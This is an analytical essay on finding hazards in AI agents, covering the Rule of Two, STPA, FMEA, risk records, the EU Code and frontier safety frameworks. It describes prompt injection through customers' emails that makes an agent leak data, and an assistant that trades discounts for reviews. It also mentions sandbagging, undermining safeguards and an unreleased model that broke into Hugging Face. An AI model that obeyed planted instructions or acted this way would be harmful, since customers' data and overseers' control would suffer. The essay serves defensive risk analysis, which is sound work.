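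The main theorem applies to the Rule of Two itself. One agent might read customers' emails and query the database, while another reads only internal notes and sends emails. Each agent satisfies the rule on its own. But if the first writes notes for the second, the pair has all three properties, and the notes can carry a stranger's instruction to the second agent. The retailer therefore has to apply the rule to every group of agents that exchange information.

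Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, an agent could browse the internet first and then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens any internal system. Over the session the agent has all three properties, but never in an order that lets private data out. Spera's model would class this agent as unsafe, because an agent in that model never loses a capability.

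OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that gives attackers fewer ways to get data out. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off several features, including agent mode. Planted instructions can still reach the model and make its answers wrong. In June 2026 Willison welcomed the setting because it appears to rely on fixed restrictions, which an attacker can't override with persuasive text, rather than on another AI system's judgement. He also pointed out that offering it implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.

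OpenAI warns that, even with the setting on, some risk may remain through apps that the user has enabled, newly discovered techniques or "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". Removing one capability from a known combination doesn't address combinations that nobody has identified.

A developer could instead leave all three properties in place and train the model, or add automatic checks, so that it rarely acts on a stranger's instructions. This changes the model's propensity and so the likelihood rating, but the combination remains. The evidence for this approach has improved. Anthropic commissioned a test from the company Trajectory Labs, which used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the automatic checks on.

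Willison wants more independent confirmation, and some caution is justified. Even if the attempts were typical of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%, or about 4% if each of the 72 scenarios counts as only one trial. Attackers also look for cases the testers left out. The result is a good reason to lower the likelihood rating for those products, but not to remove the hazard from the analysis.

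### Testing combinations of switches

Software engineers can look for failures caused by combinations of settings or inputs without testing every combination. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that, among the failures studied in several kinds of software, most required only one or two factors, such as a particular setting or input, and none required more than six. Tests that cover every pair of settings should therefore find most such failures, if the tests detect failures when they occur.

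Suppose an administrator can turn each of ARC's 13 capabilities on or off. There are 8,192 possible configurations, but seven are enough to cover every on/off combination of every pair of capabilities. In the first configuration, everything is off, which covers the case where both capabilities in a pair are off. Across the other six, each capability is on in a different set of four configurations. There are 15 such sets, which is enough for 13 capabilities. Any two sets share at least two configurations, in which both capabilities are on, and each set includes at least one configuration that the other lacks, in which only one capability is on.

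The weakness appears when a hazard needs three capabilities. The retailer's three permissions could have these patterns:

| Configuration | Reads customers' emails | Queries the database | Sends emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | Off | On | On |
| 4 | On | Off | On |
| 5 | On | Off | On |
| 6 | On | On | Off |
| 7 | On | On | Off |

The tests cover every pair in all four on/off combinations, but they never turn on the three permissions together, so no test could reveal the theft. Nine or ten of the 286 triples would have this problem, depending on which 13 of the 15 patterns the tester uses.

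An eighth configuration with everything on would include every combination of permissions. If a test failed, the tester wouldn't know which capabilities had caused the failure, but could find out by turning them off one at a time. The larger difficulty is that even then, the test reveals the theft only if one of the emails contains a planted instruction, and a tester who hasn't thought of prompt injection is unlikely to write one.

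Language models also behave less consistently than ordinary software, so the tester needs many runs of each configuration to catch a rare failure. It's reasonable to try pairs first, but the finding by Kuhn and colleagues comes from conventional software and doesn't establish that failures of agents built on language models depend on equally few factors.

This kind of testing suits granted actions because an administrator can switch them off, but model abilities have no such switch. A tester could compare different models, but they would differ in many abilities at once. Password-locked models come closer to isolating a single ability, but the tester would have to lock each ability in turn and check that the training used to lock it had not changed the others.

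### Starting from the loss

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) avoids listing combinations by starting from the outcomes people want to prevent. Nancy Leveson developed it for complex systems in which an accident can happen even though every part works as designed. The analyst first names the losses, such as the theft of customers' data, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The next step is to draw a diagram of which people and components control which others. For each control action, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe, and then works out why that might happen.

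STPA has a standard set of prompts for the third step, much like the Department of Defense's checklist of failure modes. Applied to the retailer's assistant, they might give these illustrative answers:

| Prompt | Unsafe version of "send an email" |
|---|---|
| The action doesn't happen when it should | The assistant doesn't warn customers about a recalled heater |
| The action happens when it shouldn't | The assistant sends customers' addresses to a stranger |
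| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant discusses an order before checking who is asking |
| The action stops too soon or continues too long | The assistant keeps sending reminders after the customer has replied |

To explain the second row, the analyst asks where the addresses came from and why the assistant sent them. The answers lead her to the database and the incoming email, so she finds the three-way combination without going through 286 triples. The assistant's email may have been delivered correctly, in which case a component FMEA would record the action as a success.

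As with the backward search in PRA for AI, the analyst finds routes only to the losses she has named. STPA also requires a diagram of how people and software control the system. The retailer can draw one for its assistant, but the developer of the underlying model can't draw one for every customer.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners about how they manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and recorded their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. Rismani and colleagues concluded that both methods could give this work a suitable structure, but that teams would find it hard to fit either into a fast-moving industry. First reactions can show whether people might be willing to use a method, but not which method finds more hazards.

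In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to the development of text-to-image systems. They found functional, social and ethical problems by examining development processes and interactions between models, between the product and its users, and between the teams that build it. This suggests that an FMEA can identify some interactions if its rows describe processes as well as components. For machine learning, the choice of rows may matter as much as the choice of method.

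### One row for the whole combination

An analyst can keep the FMEA format by entering a combination of capabilities in the first column as a single, higher-level function. The retailer's table would have one row for "answers customers' questions about their orders" instead of separate rows for reading emails, querying the database and sending replies. The second column would define this function as giving customers correct information about their own orders and no information about anyone else's.

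Disclosing another customer's address is now an ordinary failure of a specified function, so the analyst can derive it from the second column, rate its impact on the whole system, and list a planted instruction as one of several causes. She can keep the three separate rows for failures of one capability that don't depend on the others, such as a database query that times out.

This works well for intended combinations, because the analyst can write a specification from their purpose, but an unintended combination has no purpose. Suppose the retailer's assistant can also create discount codes to compensate customers for late deliveries, and someone tells it to improve the shop's reviews. It might start emailing customers to offer discounts in exchange for five-star reviews. The retailer gave it discount codes and email for separate reasons and never considered "buys favourable reviews" as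 a function. The analyst will add a row for that combination only after someone has imagined it or a customer has complained.

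## Revising the table, and what it can claim

An analyst who adds rows as people imagine or report new hazards can't claim that her table is complete. She can make the weaker claim that competent people searched a described system using described methods, and that they will search again if certain events occur. An auditor can check this process argument by reading the record to see whether people followed the process, but can't check that the table is complete, because nobody can compare it with hazards that haven't been found.

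In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) catalogue risk sources and safeguards for general-purpose AI. They write that engineers can never be certain they have overlooked nothing, because formal safety processes always assume that people make mistakes. They think a checklist still makes an oversight much less likely, though they give no figure. They offer their catalogue as such a checklist and warn that it isn't exhaustive.

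### What goes in the record

The retailer could attach a record like this to its table. The entries are illustrative.

| Part of the record | Entry for the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact release, with the date the retailer adopted it |
| Tools and permissions | Reads customers' emails, queries the sales database and runs scripts in a sandbox; no web access |
| Elicitation | Two testers for three days, with all the tools and 50 attempts per task; no fine-tuning |
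| Events that reopen the analysis | A new release; a new tool or permission; a published attack on a similar assistant; six months without a review |
| Analysts | One employee, and one outside tester who makes her own list before seeing the table |
| Route for incidents | Anyone in customer service can report a failure, and an analyst must add a row or explain why not within a week |
| Rejected rows | "Offers customers discounts for five-star reviews", rejected because the assistant can't create discount codes |

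The first three entries state the scope. Without them, a reader can't tell whether low ratings, such as those OpenAI based on the limits of Codex, still apply. The reader can use the entry on elicitation to judge how much weight a failed test deserves.

The last entry protects the analyst from criticism, and it also helps with later revisions because the reason it gives can stop being true. If the retailer later lets the assistant create discount codes, anyone who searches the rejected rows for "discount codes" will find a hazard that now needs a rating.

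A second analyst helps less when both analysts tend to miss the same hazards. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing a certain hazard. If their oversights were unrelated, both would miss it 9% of the time. But if that 30% includes a 15% chance that nobody in their field would think of the hazard, both will miss it about 18% of the time. An outside tester with a different background is therefore more useful than a second colleague with the same training.

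*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in February 2026, similarly advises in its section on risk identification that a risk register should include its scope and assumptions, the methods used to find the risks, and a history of changes. The paper finds that AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as help with weapons, and on propensities, such as deliberately doing badly in tests. The frameworks cover affordances and how customers deploy the model less systematically. The paper classes this as a shortcoming in implementation, so companies could correct it without new science.

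It describes unknown risks and complex interactions as a harder problem because engineers developed FMEA and similar methods for bounded, deterministic systems. The adaptations it mentions include the search by capabilities, knowledge and affordances that Wisakanto and colleagues propose. Wisakanto is also one of this paper's many authors, so the mention isn't an independent endorsement. The paper proposes no solutions of its own.

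It also repeats a warning from earlier researchers that a taxonomy without empirical data can give a misleading sense of completeness. Incident databases supply only some of that data. Many rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the failures that attracted the most attention, which aren't necessarily the most likely or the most severe. An analyst can use an incident to add a row, but she shouldn't delete a row just because the databases contain no example of it.

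### The EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, the largest developers can now commit to much of this process by signing the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signatories agree to identify and control "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks from the most powerful models to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.

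An appendix lists the possible sources of these risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, gives 37 of them:

| Kind of source | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Offensive cyber capabilities; persuasion and deception; long-term planning; using tools |
| Propensities | 10 | Inventing facts; discriminatory bias; colluding with other AI systems; unreliable performance |
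| Affordances and other sources | 13 | Access to tools; the level of human oversight; the number of users; interactions with other AI systems |

The list includes both the ability to use tools and access to them, so a signatory has to consider what the model is able to do and what it has been allowed to do. Most of the listed capabilities would be dangerous if the model had them to a high degree. Ordinary malfunction comes under propensities, where the single entry "lack of performance reliability" covers most of what a conventional FMEA would analyse.

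The drafters call the list non-exhaustive, and their glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a signatory can't stop after 37 entries. They also define a source of risk as a factor that might give rise to risk alone or in combination with others. This definition brings interactions into scope but gives no method for finding them.

Signatories compile their own list of risks from this material and from incidents, market research and information about similar models. Whatever they find, they must also assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues require some of the model's testing to be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour. This matters for completeness because open-ended testing can add rows to the table, while a fixed set of tests mostly changes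 the ratings of existing rows.

Before selling a model, a signatory must explain why its risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must reopen the assessment if one of those conditions occurs. The text from the Future of Life Institute gives other examples of events that require an update:

- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
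- People use the model differently or build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
- Researchers find better ways to test models, or reasons to doubt the earlier tests.

The list covers training, tools and better testing. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models it must also send regulators an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update has a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

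Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe. They normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. After a serious incident, a signatory has two to 15 days, depending on the harm, to send a first report. It must also look for the root cause, and tell customers and other companies how to report incidents.

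The process still has gaps. Signatories must keep a record of key decisions, but no measure explicitly requires a list of rejected risks like the one the Department of Defense requires. The company usually decides for itself whether a change is "material". A developer also can't reassess a new tool before learning that a customer has connected it.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed their lists

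OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the capabilities the company monitors because they could lead to severe harm. OpenAI published a trial version in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The second version separates "tracked" categories, which have thresholds that trigger safeguards, from "research" categories, which don't yet.

| Area | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked |
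| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, together with nuclear and radiological | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, together with biological and chemical | Research |
| Model autonomy | Tracked | Divided into AI self-improvement (tracked), long-range autonomy (research) and autonomous replication (research) |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |
| Deliberately underperforming in tests | No category | Research |
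| Undermining safeguards | No category | Research |

Research categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI says it is working on ways to measure them. They resemble a record of rows rejected from the table, with the advantage that someone has the job of reviewing them. Persuasion is neither a tracked category nor a research category.

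OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it concluded that persuasion didn't meet its criteria, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It now deals with persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. At the time of the change, its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, which removed a possible early warning for the categories it still tracks.

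Fortune (2025) found safety experts divided over the revision, with some praising its clearer categories. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected the argument about persuasion. Zvi pointed out that the highest risk level in the first version described content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and argued that a model able to do this would surely be capable of severe harm, so persuasion deserved at least a research category. The requirement that a risk be measurable is also a poor reason to leave it out of a hazard analysis, since analysts are most likely to underrate hazards that are hard to measure.

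Google DeepMind made the opposite choice. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It added deceptive alignment in February 2025 and harmful manipulation in September, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The two companies were building similar models, so the difference probably reflects their criteria for listing a capability more than what their models could do. Readers therefore need to see the criteria as well as the list.

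Outside rules can also restore a row that a company has removed. Every signatory of the EU Code must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, whatever its own framework covers. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices match the Code and a California law.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names two events that prompted the company to tighten its safeguards in August 2026: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Either would reopen an assessment under the EU Code, the first as an incident and the second as a change in capability. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting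 the framework, much of which dates from 2023, and said the new measures were more than a response to the breach.

Keeping such a process going takes money and staff time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies. Whichever account is right, a process argument depends on the people who run the process, so a major change in the team should reopen the analysis too.

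Revisions can also lose information when they merge categories. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, used to divide sources of risk into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi explains that the new version separates manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions by users or developers, but combines misaligned goals and execution errors as failures of the model. Zvi would keep both distinctions. That seems right for a hazard table, because more testing may fix a careless error but won't necessarily fix a model pursuing the wrong aim.

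### Estimating how much is still unfound

A company that logs its failures can estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. Suppose the retailer's staff have recorded 200 failures and sorted them into kinds, and 30 of those kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, puts the chance at 30 / 200, or 15%. This works because each of those 30 failures, and no other, would have been of a new kind if it had come last. If the failures were equally likely to have come in any order, the last one had a 15% chance of being of a new kind, and the chance for the next one is about the same.

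The estimate has a margin of error. If 20 other kinds of failure had occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation would put the true figure between about 7% and 23%. The trend is often more useful than a single value. If the log grew to 400 failures and only 12 kinds had occurred once, the estimate would fall to 3%. That drop would give an analyst a better reason to end her search than having run out of ideas.

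The method assumes that failures are independent and that future ones will come from the same source as past ones. A new tool breaks the second assumption. Suppose the retailer lets the assistant issue refunds for the first time, and a fifth of all failures now involve refunds. The next refund failure will be of a new kind, so the chance that the next failure is new rises to about 32% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15). An analyst who relied on the old log would still report 15%. A new model is worse because it may change how often every kind of failure occurs, which would make the old log little use for predicting the next failure. Attackers also break the second assumption, since they look for weaknesses that the retailer hasn't seen.

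The staff must also sort failures consistently, because dividing them more finely would raise the estimate even if the assistant hadn't changed.

Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate ignores how severe each failure is. Suppose each of the 30 one-off failures cost the retailer $100. By the same reasoning, new kinds of failure should cost about $15 per failure, averaged over all failures (30 × $100 ÷ 200). Now suppose that one failure in 100,000 empties the company's bank account of $10 million. That adds an average of $100 per failure, far more than the $15 estimate, but a log of 200 failures would miss it 99.8% of the time.

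Software researchers have used the same estimate to judge whether more fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, is likely to reveal anything new. It could also help in red teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But red teamers tend to follow a successful attack with many variations on it, and the repetition makes the estimate too low. Counting each tester's whole campaign against one weakness as a single observation would reduce this problem.

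No established method does this for general-purpose models. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release among the problems that still need research. Their report sets out research priorities that more than 100 contributors agreed on in Singapore.

### When a good process misses the worst hazard

A company can follow every step and still miss the most important hazard. An auditor can confirm that the analysts held their reviews on time, but not that they asked the right question. The record may even lead managers to release a system they would otherwise have held back, because a long file with outside reviewers' names on it looks like evidence of safety.

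The Hugging Face breach shows that an analysis can include the right capability and still miss a failure. OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity since 2023, but the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased. An analysis that covered models only after release would have had no row for this failure, even if it were otherwise sound.

Defenders of process arguments can reply that any other way of looking for hazards may also miss the decisive one, and that a good process makes such a miss less likely and helps people notice it sooner. A good process should also prevent many better-understood failures. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so companies have much to gain from applying them.

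This reply is convincing when a company can survive its first encounter with a hazard and learn from it. It's much weaker when the first incident could be catastrophic, because adding a row to the table afterwards is useless if the harm can't be undone. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by requiring a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and the accuracy of similar past assessments. But a margin on a known risk doesn't protect against risks missing from the table.

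The company has to guard against unknown hazards by limiting what the system can do. If the payment system pays out no more than $5,000 in refunds a day, a refund failure that nobody has imagined can cost the retailer at most $5,000 before the next morning's check. A careful process is a good reason to run the assistant under those limits, but it does little to justify removing them.
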